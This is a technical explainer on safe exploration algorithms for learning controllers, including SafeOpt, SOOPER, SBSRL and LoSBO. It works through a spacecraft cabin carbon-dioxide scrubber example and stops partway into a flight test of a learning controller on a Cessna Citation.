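| Knowledge of the setting | Least it might remove (kg an hour) | Longest trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42 minutes |
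| Standard deviation of 0.020 | 0.090 | 76 minutes |
| Standard deviation of 0.008 | 0.126 | 113 minutes |
| Exact | 0.150 | 167 minutes |

The first row shows that learning can start without any model of the new setting, because even a scrubber that removed nothing would leave 42 minutes. The last row shows what a controller would allow if it used the average prediction and ignored its uncertainty. If the scrubber actually removed only 0.090 kg an hour, that trial would end at 3.28 mmHg.

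More data do not always lead to longer trials. If the 21 measurements also lowered the prediction from 0.150 to 0.130 kg an hour, the longest trial allowed would be 89 minutes, and the filter would still refuse a 90-minute one. Setting β to 4.6 would lower the limits from 76 and 113 minutes to 58 and 96, so engineers would have to shorten the early trials, though the 90-minute trial would eventually pass. If the instrument that measures removal always reads too high, all 21 measurements share the error, and the calculated 0.008 is too small.

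Instead of relying on a prediction, a monitor could end the trial as soon as the pressure approached 2.58 mmHg. That works if the trial can stop at any moment and the pressure sensor is reliable. The prediction is useful when an interrupted trial would be wasted, or when the equipment has to finish a cycle before it can return to normal. It also gives the engineers a time limit that does not depend on the sensor.

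Even if the scrubber were known to remove exactly 0.150 kg an hour, the trial could last only 167 minutes, because the calculation assumes that the crew produces 0.200 kg an hour. Four sleeping astronauts produce only about 0.110 kg an hour. While they sleep, the trial could last almost seven hours even if the scrubber removed only 0.090 kg an hour, the original worst case, provided that the controller ends the trial when someone wakes. At the later figure of 0.126 kg an hour, the scrubber would keep up with the sleeping crew, and the trial could last all night.

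## Algorithms that widen the tested range step by step

In the cabin example, three 70-minute trials gave the safety filter enough data to allow a 90-minute one. Several algorithms generalize this procedure. The learner starts with a trial known to be safe, uses the results to justify one that goes slightly further, and repeats.

### SafeOpt

In 2015 Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced SafeOpt, which looks for the best setting of a machine without testing unsafe ones. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that SafeOpt needs at least one setting already known to be safe. It also needs a Gaussian process, which supplies bounds for untested settings, and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply the response can change from one setting to the next.

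Suppose engineers want the cabin fan speed that saves the most power. A slower fan uses less power but may make the cooling equipment work harder, so nobody knows the net saving in advance. With the crew at their average output, the pressure must settle at or below the recoverable limit of 2.58 mmHg. Engineers are sure that slowing the fan by one percentage point raises the settled pressure by at most 0.08 mmHg. So far the fan has run only at 50%, and the learner has these bounds:

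| Fan speed | Settled pressure (mmHg) | Power saved (W) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.97 to 2.03 | 0 |
| 47% | 2.02 to 2.26 | 4 to 14 |
| 44% | 2.05 to 2.50 | 2 to 30 |
| 41% | 2.05 to 2.80 | 0 to 40 |
| 38% | 2.05 to 3.15 | 0 to 50 |

One cycle of SafeOpt then goes as follows:

1. **Find the safe settings.** The learner takes the upper bound at a setting known to be safe and adds 0.08 for each percentage point of distance. Starting from 50%, this gives 2.27 mmHg at 47%, 2.51 at 44% and 2.75 at 41%. The learner may therefore try 47% and 44%, but not 41%.
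2. **Find the safe settings that might be best.** A speed of 47% saves at least 4 W, so any safe setting that could save 4 W or more is still a candidate. Both 47% and 44% qualify.
3. **Find the safe settings that might enlarge the safe set.** Here the learner assumes the best result its bounds allow. A pressure of 2.05 at 44% would make 41% safe, because 2.05 + 0.24 = 2.29. Testing 47% could do the same. Another test at 50% could not, because 1.97 + 0.72 = 2.69.
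4. **Test the most uncertain of these candidates**, which is 44%.
5. **Update the bounds** and start again.

Suppose the test narrows the pressure at 44% to between 2.24 and 2.30 mmHg, and the saving to between 15 and 19 W. The pressure at 41% can then be at most 2.30 + 0.24 = 2.54 mmHg, so that speed is safe to try. The learner drops 47%, because it can save at most 14 W, less than 44% does. It then tests 41% and finds a pressure of 2.41 to 2.47 mmHg and a saving of 10 to 14 W. Even if the pressure at 41% is only 2.41 mmHg, the pressure at 38% could reach 2.41 + 0.24 = 2.65 mmHg, which is above the limit. The search therefore ends, and the fan runs at 44%. In the cabin model, the pressure at 38% would have settled at 2.63 mmHg, also above the limit. With a finer list of speeds, the learner could also have tried 40%, which is safe.

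*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several limits at once and proves that if the safe set can grow, it does so after a finite number of tests. The proof relies on repeated tests of a fixed set of candidates continuing to reduce the uncertainty about them. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) gives each limit its own Gaussian process, so engineers can set the accepted risk through the confidence multiplier β.

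*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapts the algorithm to tune a drone's controller using only the Gaussian process's bounds, without a Lipschitz constant. The most uncertain settings usually lie on the edge of the safe set, so testing them is an efficient way to enlarge it.

Old test results become less reliable as the scrubber clogs. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) adds an allowance for time to the one for distance. If clogging can raise the settled pressure by 0.02 mmHg a day, the test at 44% justifies a trial at 41% for two days, because 2.54 + 0.04 = 2.58. On the third day the learner would have to test 44% again.

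SafeOpt suits choosing a few fixed settings. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, note that methods of this type can handle only a few parameters and typically ignore how one state leads to the next. A controller that should respond differently at 2.1 and 2.5 mmHg needs a method that accounts for the state.

### Learning-based predictive control

In 2018 Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues combined a learned model with model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead. The learned model, a Gaussian process, predicts a range of possible states after each command, and every range must stay within the limits.

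The procedure closely resembles the predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger, except that the planner chooses the commands itself instead of correcting a learner's proposals. The tested range widens because new data reduce the uncertainty in the predictions, so plans can go further from the terminal safe set before they have to return.

Vignola and colleagues point out that the method has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which takes a lot of computation. Wendl and colleagues note that such methods do not guarantee that the learner will eventually find the best policy. Two algorithms from 2026 do most of their computing between runs and have guarantees for both performance and safety.

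### SOOPER: hand over before the budget runs out

The algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, called SOOPER, starts with a conservative policy that engineers have prepared from a simulator or from recorded data. Learning proceeds in episodes, with a reset after each:

1. The new policy proposes a command.
2. SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the plant carries out this command and the conservative policy takes over afterwards.
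3. If the total is below the safety budget, SOOPER sends the command. Otherwise, the conservative policy acts.
4. After the episode, SOOPER updates its model of the plant and trains a better policy inside that model.

SOOPER makes its forecast pessimistic by adding a penalty at each predicted step in proportion to the model's uncertainty there. This avoids an intractable search for the worst plausible system dynamics.

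Suppose the budget is 10 minutes a night above 2.5 mmHg. The cabin has already spent 4 minutes there and is forecast to spend 5 more. The total is 9, so the new policy continues. If its next command would raise the forecast to 7, the total would be 11 and the conservative policy would act instead.

During training in the model, the learner gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states and commands, which encourages exploration. A simulated run also ends whenever SOOPER would have switched to the conservative policy, and from then on the learner is credited only with the reward that policy would earn at worst. The learner therefore does better by avoiding handovers when a safe alternative would earn more reward. In the experiments, handovers became rarer as training went on, whereas some of the learners that Hamilton and colleagues trained came to depend on their backup. When Wendl and colleagues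 removed the early endings, costs stayed high on two tasks.

SOOPER guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. It also guarantees that the average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero with more episodes. These guarantees require noise of a known kind, known bounds on how irregular the plant can be, and a conservative policy that is safe for every plant the initial model allows. From every state, that policy must also cost no more than the best safe policy.

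In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained the conservative policies on systems that differed from the ones used for testing. SOOPER stayed within its budget on all five tasks and performed at least as well as any other method that did. It also stayed within budget when the researchers disturbed each command by up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1. In another experiment, they halved the width of a robot's goal. Learners that started from scratch did not master the task in 200 episodes, even with a safe backup, while SOOPER learned it by starting from its conservative policy. The backup policy thus also reduced the exploration needed, because it already steered the robot roughly toward the goal.

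Wendl and colleagues also tested SOOPER on the small race car that Vignola and colleagues later used. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its conservative policy and kept within its safety budget, which counted the car's kinetic energy when it hit a tyre, so a gentle bump used up less of the budget than a crash.

### SBSRL: pass the test in every sampled plant

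SOOPER makes a single forecast and adds a penalty for uncertainty. Vignola and colleagues, whose algorithm is called SBSRL, instead try each policy on a collection of plausible plants. The steps are:

1. Draw a number of possible plants from the initial Gaussian process.
2. Adjust each one wherever it falls outside the bounds that the latest data support.
3. Among the policies that stay within a slightly reduced budget in every sampled plant, choose the one with the highest predicted reward that also promises enough new information.
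4. Run it for one episode, update the bounds and return to step 2.
5. When no safe policy promises enough information, stop exploring and keep the best safe policy.

A stricter version for the cabin might use five possible scrubbers that remove 0.10, 0.13, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.19 kg of carbon dioxide an hour at the low-power setting. The crew may produce 0.200 kg an hour, and the cabin can take another 139 g before it reaches the recoverable limit. The weakest scrubber limits the trial to 83 minutes, whereas a check on the average of the five, 0.146 kg an hour, would allow 154 minutes. If the real scrubber removed only 0.09 kg an hour, even the 83-minute trial would exceed the limit. SBSRL reduces the budget to cover the difference between the real plant and the closest sample, but it still needs a sample close to the real plant.

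If each draw has at least a chance q of being close enough, the number of samples needed is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − q)

A plant with one state variable requires about 1,125 samples when δ is 0.01 and q is 0.0041. The theory multiplies the chances for separate variables, so two such variables would need about 276,000. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian-process experiments and five neural networks for larger problems. They describe the neural version as a heuristic to which their theorems do not apply.

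With enough samples, there is a probability of at least 1 − 2δ that every policy SBSRL runs keeps its expected cost within the budget. Exploration ends after a finite number of episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those the learner can reach through a continuous series of safe changes. If the cabin's most efficient fan schedule lies beyond a range of unsafe ones, the learner will not find it.

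SBSRL replaces SOOPER's exploration bonus, whose size needs careful tuning, with an information requirement. When the most rewarding policy is informative enough, SBSRL runs it. On a simulated pendulum, SBSRL reached good performance sooner than a method that only explored for its first three or five episodes.

In simulations of five larger tasks, the neural version stayed safe in all 25 runs of each task and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. On the race car, Vignola and colleagues began with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy, then ran 75 episodes in each of three repetitions. They set the budget high enough to allow light contact with the tyres.

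SOOPER has an advantage for a crewed system because it can hand over control mid-episode if safety costs mount. SBSRL checks a policy beforehand and then runs it for the whole episode, so engineers would want to add a safety filter.

### The feasible-zone equilibrium

In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) argue that the safe range and the model limit each other. The learner can collect data only within the range known to be safe, and it can extend that range only by improving its model.

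They define a feasible zone as a set of pairs, each made up of a state and a command. Every state in the zone must satisfy the limits, and every outcome the model considers possible must lead to another state in the zone. Their algorithm, SEE, repeats two steps:

1. **Find the largest feasible zone for the current model.** For each pair, the algorithm works out how soon a limit could be broken under the worst outcomes and the best later commands. The zone consists of the pairs from which this never happens.
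2. **Find the least uncertain model for that zone.** The learner tries every pair in the zone and records what happens. It then rules out any outcome elsewhere that would require the plant's response to change more steeply than the Lipschitz constant allows.

The zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. Once both stop changing, they have reached an equilibrium, and no further safe exploration is possible without additional assumptions. Yang and colleagues also prove that the zone can grow only if the learner uses data from inside it to rule out some outcomes outside it. Some assumption about continuity is therefore unavoidable.

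The guarantee is stricter than those of SOOPER and SBSRL, because it allows no limit violations at all. It applies to plants without random noise, and the initial model must include the true outcome of every command. Yang and colleagues tested SEE on three simulated systems, without a single violation:

| System | Rounds until equilibrium | Share of the true largest zone reached |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a mass pushed along a line) | 8 | 100% |
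| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

The results were very sensitive to prior knowledge. The double integrator has a true Lipschitz constant of 1.73. The learner reached the whole zone with an estimate of 1.90, but only 1% of it with an estimate of 2.00, about 16% too high. It also reached no more than 1% when it began with exact knowledge of a smaller region around the starting point.

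The fan example shows the same effect. If engineers allowed for a rise of 0.12 mmHg per percentage point instead of 0.08, SafeOpt would never go below 44% with the same five speeds. At 0.20, it would stay at 50%. A high estimate protects the crew but may prevent the algorithm from learning anything. Yang and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering the estimate gradually, but never below the true value, which engineers may not know.

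SEE also needs a lot of testing and computation. The double integrator has 6,355 pairs of states and commands. A cabin controller that spent six minutes on each pair would take 26 days to try that many once. Doubling the number of pairs can make the model update take eight times as long.

### Exploring when no command is certified

The methods described so far use only commands that they can show to be safe, but a sudden fault may leave the controller with none. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) proposes exploring at that point, without a backup controller.

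Their method uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set. A Gaussian process gives a lower and an upper bound on how fast h would change under each command:

1. If the lower bound for some command is good enough, apply the ordinary safety filter.
2. If no command passes, choose the one with the highest upper bound, meaning the one that might turn out safest.
3. Hold it briefly, measure the result and update the model.
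4. Check again whether any command passes.

Suppose a fault changes how the cabin's scrubber responds to the fan, and the pressure is 2.50 mmHg. With the barrier filter described earlier, the scrubber must remove at least 0.756 mmHg an hour. The model predicts that it will remove between 0.60 and 0.70 mmHg an hour at a fan speed of 70%, and between 0.40 and 1.10 at full speed. Full speed might not remove enough, but it is the only one of the two that could, so the controller tries it. If the controller measures a removal rate of 0.90 with a small error, the filter can work again.

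Capone and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the plant stays in the safe set and exploration ends after a finite number of measurements. They assume that a good enough command always exists, and that engineers know a valid barrier function but not how the plant responds. They also assume that the plant's speed of change has a known limit and that the controller takes measurements fast enough.

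The method was tested only in simulation, with measurements every 0.00001 seconds. In a cruise-control task, a car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front. The controller explored often at the start, and after about 6 seconds the filter could always find a safe command. In a drone task, this took about 2 seconds. In 100 runs of each task from different starting points, the method sometimes failed when measurements were less frequent, but less often than random exploration.

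In the cabin, a scrubber that removed nothing would let the pressure rise from 2.50 to 2.58 mmHg in less than six minutes, so a controller that measured once every six minutes would have no time for a second attempt. Starting a backup scrubber is the better response if one is available, so exploration of this kind makes sense for a crew only when every backup has failed.

### Learning a plant with random disturbances

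Sometimes the main unknown is the randomness itself, such as gusts of wind around a drone. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, estimate three things together: where the plant will go, how likely it is to be safe, and how likely it is to end where a reset is possible. The method starts with one control known to be safe and one known to allow a reset. (A control here means a whole plan of commands over time.) It then repeats these steps:

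1. List the controls whose estimated chances of safety and of a reset exceed the required thresholds, even after a deduction for uncertainty.
2. Run the most uncertain of them many times from the same starting conditions.
3. Update all three estimates, and stop when the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

The algorithm guarantees that, with high probability, every control tested meets both thresholds. However, the safety threshold applies to each moment separately, so a 90% threshold could still allow far more than 10% of runs to break a limit at some point.

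Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the method on a simulated object moving in two dimensions, with 1,000 rounds of learning for each threshold:

| Required chance of safety and of a reset | Mean squared error of the safety estimates |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| None | 0.002 |

The errors cover the whole range of controls, including many that a strict threshold never let the learner try. A cautious learner's model was therefore poor outside its safe range. That is acceptable if the plant never leaves that range, but the model would be little help if a fault pushed the plant out.

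The theory also requires more data than a spacecraft can supply, though a simulator can supply it. For a sufficiently smooth plant, the number of runs per control grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of rounds, so ten times as many rounds would need at least a thousand times as many runs of each control.

### How the methods compare

The guarantees hold only while the assumptions behind them do.

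| Method | What engineers must supply | What it guarantees | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | A safe setting and bounds on the response | Each tested setting is within the limits, with high probability | Tuning of drone controllers |
| Learning-based predictive control | A terminal safe set and a controller for it | Each plan can end safely, with high probability | Simulation |
| SOOPER | A conservative policy that is safe in every plausible plant | Expected cost is within budget in every episode, with high probability | Simulation and a small race car |
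| SBSRL | An initial model under which at least one policy is safe | The same as SOOPER | Simulation and a small race car |
| Feasible-zone equilibrium | A model that includes the truth, and a Lipschitz constant | No violations, in a plant without noise | Simulation |
| On-the-fly bandit exploration | A valid barrier function and fast measurements | The plant stays in the safe set, with high probability | Simulation |
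| Safe learning of stochastic dynamics | A safe control and one that allows a reset | The chance of being safe at each moment meets a threshold, with high probability | Simulation |

The hardware in these tests carried nobody. If a race car hits a tyre, a researcher can put it back at the start.

Most of the methods depend on some form of reset. SOOPER and SBSRL learn in episodes, and Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively requires manual resets, which are difficult in practice. Yang and colleagues assume that a trial can start from any state. Brogat-Motte and colleagues give the example of a chemical reactor that operators can often reset only in the early stages, before irreversible reactions occur. Wendl and colleagues list learning from one continuous run, without resets, as an unsolved problem. On-the-fly bandit exploration works within a single run, but it is meant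 to restore safety, not to improve performance.

Engineers can only partly reset a cabin. With a clean scrubber and the crew at their average output, full fan speed would bring the pressure from 2.5 back to 2.0 mmHg in about 34 minutes, so they could treat each night as an episode. But this would not remove dust from the scrubber or renew used canisters. On the hundredth night, the learner would start at the same pressure as on the first, but with over three months of dust in the scrubber.

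## What happens when the uncertainty model is wrong

The 2001 argument relies on a controller's model of its own uncertainty to prevent risky experiments. This works only if the real plant is among those the model treats as plausible. Data from the plant cannot fully settle whether it is, because they come only from commands that someone already considered safe.

### Assumptions that no algorithm avoids

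Vignola and colleagues, who design safe exploration algorithms, call the problem ill-posed without prior knowledge. Capone and colleagues write that estimating a learned model's worst-case error is impossible in a general setting. Their own method needs neither a backup controller nor an initial model of the plant, but it still requires engineers to know the smoothness bound B.

The guarantees for SOOPER and SBSRL also assume that engineers know B. On the race car, both teams instead used the disagreement among neural networks. Wendl and colleagues report that this gave reliable estimates in practice, but the theorems do not cover it.

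A learning controller also needs a safe policy to start from. For the race car, Wendl and colleagues took it from a physics-based simulator, and for one simulated task they trained it on two million recorded steps. Vignola and colleagues started from about seven minutes of recorded driving. In their larger simulated tasks, the policy that generated the first data may have been unsafe. That is harmless in a simulator, but aboard a spacecraft the crew would be breathing the air while such a policy collected data. A crewed system would therefore have to get its first policy from conventional engineering, and its first data from ground tests and ordinary operation.

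### Guessed confidence multipliers

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, by Fiedler, Menn and two colleagues, is the main critique of how researchers use these bounds. It examines SafeOpt and its variants, whose safety depends on the confidence multiplier β. As far as the team could tell, every implementation had replaced the calculated β with a convenient constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. The drone-tuning work described earlier used 2. The theory gives no guarantee for such constants, including the β of 3 guessed in the cabin example.

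The team first tested the bounds themselves on 100 randomly generated functions with a B of 10, using 10,000 sets of noisy data for each. With β at 2, the bounds failed to contain the whole function in 27% of the data sets on average, and the failure rate was much higher for some functions than for others. The test was hard because the data covered only a quarter of the range over which the team checked the bounds.

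They then let several versions of SafeOpt choose 20 settings per run, with 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions. "Final performance" is how much of the possible improvement over the safety threshold the algorithm achieved:

| Version | Never started exploring | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 89% |
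| β calculated, B too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 89% |
| β calculated, B correct (10) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| β calculated, B too high (20) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| LoSBO (no B needed for safety) | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

The worst function matters most for a crew, because a spacecraft has one scrubber with one response curve, and nobody knows in advance whether that curve is an easy one. Even if the violation rate averages 4% across functions, the rate for that scrubber could be 29%.

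The table also suggests why people guess. With β calculated from the correct B, no run was unsafe, but almost a third never started. Doubling B to be careful stopped two thirds of them. The cabin shows the same effect. A B of 1 gave a β of about 4.6 and a first trial of up to 58 minutes. Raising B to 3.9 raises β to about 7.5, so the least the scrubber might remove is

0.150 − 7.5 × 0.020 = 0 kg an hour

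The trial may then last 42 minutes, the same as with no model at all.

### Limiting the slope instead

Real-β-SafeOpt, the team's first remedy, calculates β properly, using a newer formula that relies on the data actually collected instead of the most informative data possible. But it still requires B. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that control engineers currently have no way to derive a reliable B from the knowledge they usually have.

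Their second remedy, LoSBO, removes β and B from the safety check. It needs only a Lipschitz constant and E, the largest possible measurement error. In the cabin, a new fan speed would be acceptable if

measured pressure + E + 0.08 × (percentage points from the tested speed) ≤ 2.58

With a reading of 2.27 mmHg at 44% and an E of 0.03, a speed of 41% passes, because 2.27 + 0.03 + 0.24 = 2.54. The Gaussian process still suggests which safe speed to try next. If it is wrong, the search may take longer or miss the best speed, but every speed it tries is safe as long as the two limits are correct.

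An engineer can at least give reasons for a limit on the slope. In the cabin model, the settled pressure is inversely proportional to fan speed. With a clean scrubber, each percentage-point reduction in fan speed raises the pressure by 0.04 mmHg at 50% and by about 0.06 mmHg at 41%. These figures support a slope limit of 0.08 with some margin, provided that the scrubber still follows the model at those speeds.

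Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that both of LoSBO's limits are unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating B. Their objection is fair, because LoSBO's perfect record came with a Lipschitz constant that the team had computed from the test function itself and raised by 10%, which nobody can do with a real scrubber. A slope limit still has an advantage, since physics or a detailed simulation may supply one before the first trial. Estimating it from trials would require those trials to be safe already.

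There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore well, though it did in the experiments. It can cause false alarms too. If the sensor may be off by 0.03 mmHg, a safe pressure of 2.57 mmHg can read as 2.60 and trigger an emergency stop. The team suggests doubling E to prevent this, though this would make the safe range smaller.

### Estimating the smoothness bound from data

Other researchers have tried to learn B instead of avoiding it. *PACSBO* (2024) proposes an algorithm that estimates B during the search. But a finite set of measurements normally gives only a lower limit on B, because the fitted curve is the smoothest one through the points and the true curve may have a bump between them. For example, a fan might resonate at 43% when engineers have tested only 41% and 44%.

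*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* estimates where this lower limit would level off as the sample points become denser. The method requires noise-free measurements and the freedom to sample safely. A simulator offers both, but the resulting B would apply to the simulator, not to the worn scrubber aboard. The method also doesn't cover the popular Gaussian kernel.

Tokmak and colleagues estimate B while exploring. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far, calculates how irregular each one is, and sets B near the top of the resulting range. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for two. In simulation, they tuned policies for six tasks after changing the conditions, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander. Their method stayed safe and improved the reward on all six, while SafeOpt with a low guess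 for B crashed the lander. On a real pendulum, their method improved the controller in 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment.

The guarantee is weaker than this record. With the settings they used, the chance that B is high enough is at least 90%, and the chance that the bounds then hold is at least 99%, so the guaranteed chance of staying safe is only

0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89

Even this figure assumes that the real function resembles the random ones, which Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge imposes a prior. Their method replaces a guess about one number with a guess about what kinds of function are likely, and data can correct only part of the second guess.

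### A cabin trial without a pressure reading

Suppose the cabin's low-power setting really removes 0.095 kg of carbon dioxide an hour. The model predicts 0.150 with a standard deviation of 0.020, so the true rate is 2.75 standard deviations below the prediction. The carbon dioxide sensor has failed, and the trial runs for its full allowed time. The crew produce their maximum of 0.200 kg an hour, so carbon dioxide builds up at 0.105 kg an hour. When the trial ends, the scrubber fails completely and the crew wait 30 minutes for the backup.

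| β | Least removal expected (kg an hour) | Allowed time | Pressure at the end of the trial | Peak before the backup runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.090 | 76 minutes | 2.56 mmHg | 2.97 mmHg |
| 2 | 0.110 | 93 minutes | 2.68 mmHg | 3.10 mmHg |

The cabin stays just below its 3 mmHg ceiling with β at 3 but exceeds it with β at 2. If errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a removal rate this low, an error of 2.75 standard deviations, is about 0.3%. But the standard deviation may itself be wrong, and if it should have been 0.040, the chance is about 8%.

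A working pressure monitor would have stopped the longer trial at 2.58 mmHg, after about 79 minutes, and the pressure would have peaked at 3.00 mmHg. Engineers use both a time limit and a monitor because the time limit fails when the model is too optimistic and the monitor fails when the sensor is wrong, so a single fault is less likely to defeat both.

A single fault can still make both the model and the monitor wrong if they use the same sensor. Suppose the sensor is accurate at 2.0 mmHg but shows only 80% of any rise above that. The learner then calculates that carbon dioxide is building up at 0.084 kg an hour instead of 0.105, and estimates that the scrubber removes 0.116 kg an hour. The monitor, set to act at a reading of 2.58 mmHg, acts at a true pressure of about 2.73 mmHg. Measuring removal with a separate instrument would keep one fault from affecting both.

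### Changes that old data cannot foresee

Most of these methods assume that the plant stays the same. In SafeOpt, a setting that has qualified as safe stays on the list of safe settings. SOOPER and SBSRL keep only the possibilities that satisfy the bounds from every past episode. Relying on old results in this way makes good use of the data under that assumption, but it can be dangerous if the plant changes.

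For example, early trials might show that the scrubber removes between 0.126 and 0.174 kg an hour. Dust then reduces the true rate to 0.110, and recent data alone would give a range of 0.100 to 0.130. A controller that keeps only the rates that fit both ranges would estimate between 0.126 and 0.130, which is a narrower range than before but excludes the true rate. It would allow a trial of 113 minutes, which could end at 2.71 mmHg and peak at 3.13 if the scrubber then failed. If the two ranges did not overlap, the controller could at least detect that something had changed.

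The crew can also raise carbon dioxide above the planned level while the scrubber works exactly as predicted. If one astronaut exercises hard for half an hour while the other three sleep, the crew gives off about 91 g more carbon dioxide than the plan allows for. A trial designed to end at or below 2.58 mmHg could then end at 2.96. More data about the scrubber would not prevent this, so the crew would have to postpone hard exercise until the trial is over.

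When the crew is quiet, the learner can make the more dangerous error of overestimating the scrubber. If it assumes the average carbon dioxide output of 0.173 kg an hour while all four astronauts are asleep and producing 0.110 kg, it overestimates the scrubber's removal rate by 0.063 kg an hour and may allow a longer trial the next day.

Sensors drift as well. LoSBO's proof allows the error bound E to vary with time, so engineers can increase it as time passes since the last calibration. If the sensor may drift by 0.01 mmHg a week, E grows from 0.03 to 0.08 in five weeks. The move from 44% to 41% then fails the check, because 2.27 + 0.08 + 0.24 = 2.59, and the learner has to wait for a recalibration. A sensor that sticks at one value is harder to allow for, because its error can exceed any modest E. The controller can look for this fault by checking whether readings stay constant when the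 fan speed changes.

### Forgetting old data

The usual remedy for slow drift is to give recent data more weight. A simple version updates the estimate after each new measurement:

new estimate = φ × old estimate + (1 − φ) × new measurement

The forgetting factor φ is between 0 and 1. With φ at 0.9, each measurement counts 90% as much as the one after it, so one from ten steps ago counts about 35% as much as the latest.

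Suppose the scrubber loses 0.0005 kg an hour of removal each day, and the controller runs one 70-minute trial a day. Each trial gives seven measurements, whose average has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.015. The choice of φ then has two effects, in kg an hour:

| φ | Standard deviation of the estimate | How far the estimate lags behind the drift | Margin needed (three standard deviations plus the lag) |
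|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0087 | 0.0005 | 0.027 |
| 0.9 | 0.0034 | 0.0045 | 0.015 |
| 0.98 | 0.0015 | 0.0245 | 0.029 |

If a controller forgets old data too fast, its estimate follows the noise. If it forgets too slowly, its estimate lags behind the scrubber's actual condition and makes the scrubber seem cleaner than it is. The second error is more misleading. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, the calculated uncertainty is the smallest in the table, but the estimate is too high by 16 times that amount. The calculation includes the lag only if engineers add an allowance for the fastest plausible drift, which they also have to assume.

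Forgetting also discards knowledge about settings the controller no longer uses. After a month at 50% fan speed, it may have little usable evidence left about 40%. It must then widen its bounds there and return to that speed gradually, through shorter trials, so faster forgetting leads to more experiments with people aboard.

### Detecting a change and starting again

An estimator with a forgetting factor suited to slow clogging adapts too slowly when an inlet suddenly blocks. To detect abrupt changes, engineers can add a separate test that compares each measurement with the model's prediction.

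Suppose removal suddenly drops from 0.150 to 0.110 kg an hour, and each ten-minute measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.040. An alarm set off by a single reading below 0.030 would need 44 measurements on average to detect the drop, or more than seven hours of trials. It would give a false alarm about once in 740 measurements.

A cumulative sum test does better by adding up small shortfalls. After each measurement, the controller calculates how far the reading is below 0.150, subtracts an allowance of 0.020, and adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes 0.200. The test detects the drop after about ten measurements on average and gives a false alarm about once in 930 measurements.

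Ten measurements still take 100 minutes, longer than the 76-minute trial. The test can therefore protect later trials, but often not the one in which the change happens. That trial depends on the pressure monitor, the time limit and the backup for its safety.

After an alarm, the controller can discard its old data and return to the setting that engineers trusted before learning began. A false alarm needlessly cuts the longest permitted trial from 113 minutes to 42, the limit when no model is used. At seven measurements a day, false alarms would occur about every 133 days, so at least one is likely during a six-month mission.

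The old starting point may no longer be safe either. At the crew's highest allowed output, a fan speed of 50% keeps the pressure at or below 2.58 mmHg only if the scrubber has lost less than about 11% of its effectiveness. Full speed keeps it within that limit up to a loss of about 55%. After an unexplained change, the controller should therefore run the fan at full speed, and start the backup if the pressure keeps rising or the sensor may be unreliable.

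## Flight trials with crew aboard

Nearly all the learning controllers described so far ran in simulators or on machines with nobody aboard. In November 2022, researchers from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) let one learn in flight on a business jet with a crew aboard. This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing the 2001 argument on a crewed machine.

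### Learning to control a Citation

In *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (2024), Konatala, Milz and colleagues describe testing a learning controller on a Cessna Citation II, which TU Delft and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre operate as a flying laboratory. They want a controller that could help a crew recover a damaged aircraft. Conventional flight controllers often depend on a model of the aircraft, and nobody can be confident in that model after a failure. The team's controller therefore started each trial with no model of the Citation, and the team erased what it had learned before the next trial.

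The controller's task was to make the aircraft pitch (raise or lower its nose) or roll at a rate that a computer program set. It learned in three steps:

1. Fit a model of small changes. Using the latest measurements, the learner estimated F and G in the equation: next change in state = F × last change in state + G × change in control. G describes how strongly the control surfaces act, and in which direction. The learner updated both 1,000 times a second.
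2. Estimate a value function, which predicts the total future cost from the present state. Straying from the target rate has a cost, and so does deflecting the control surfaces. This step took more computing, so it ran 20 times a second.
3. Update the policy by choosing the change in control that gives the lowest predicted cost.

With a single state x (the pitch rate, with a target of zero) and a single control surface at deflection δ, the third step becomes

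Δδ = −(R·δ + γ·P·G·(x + F·Δx)) / (R + γ·P·G²)

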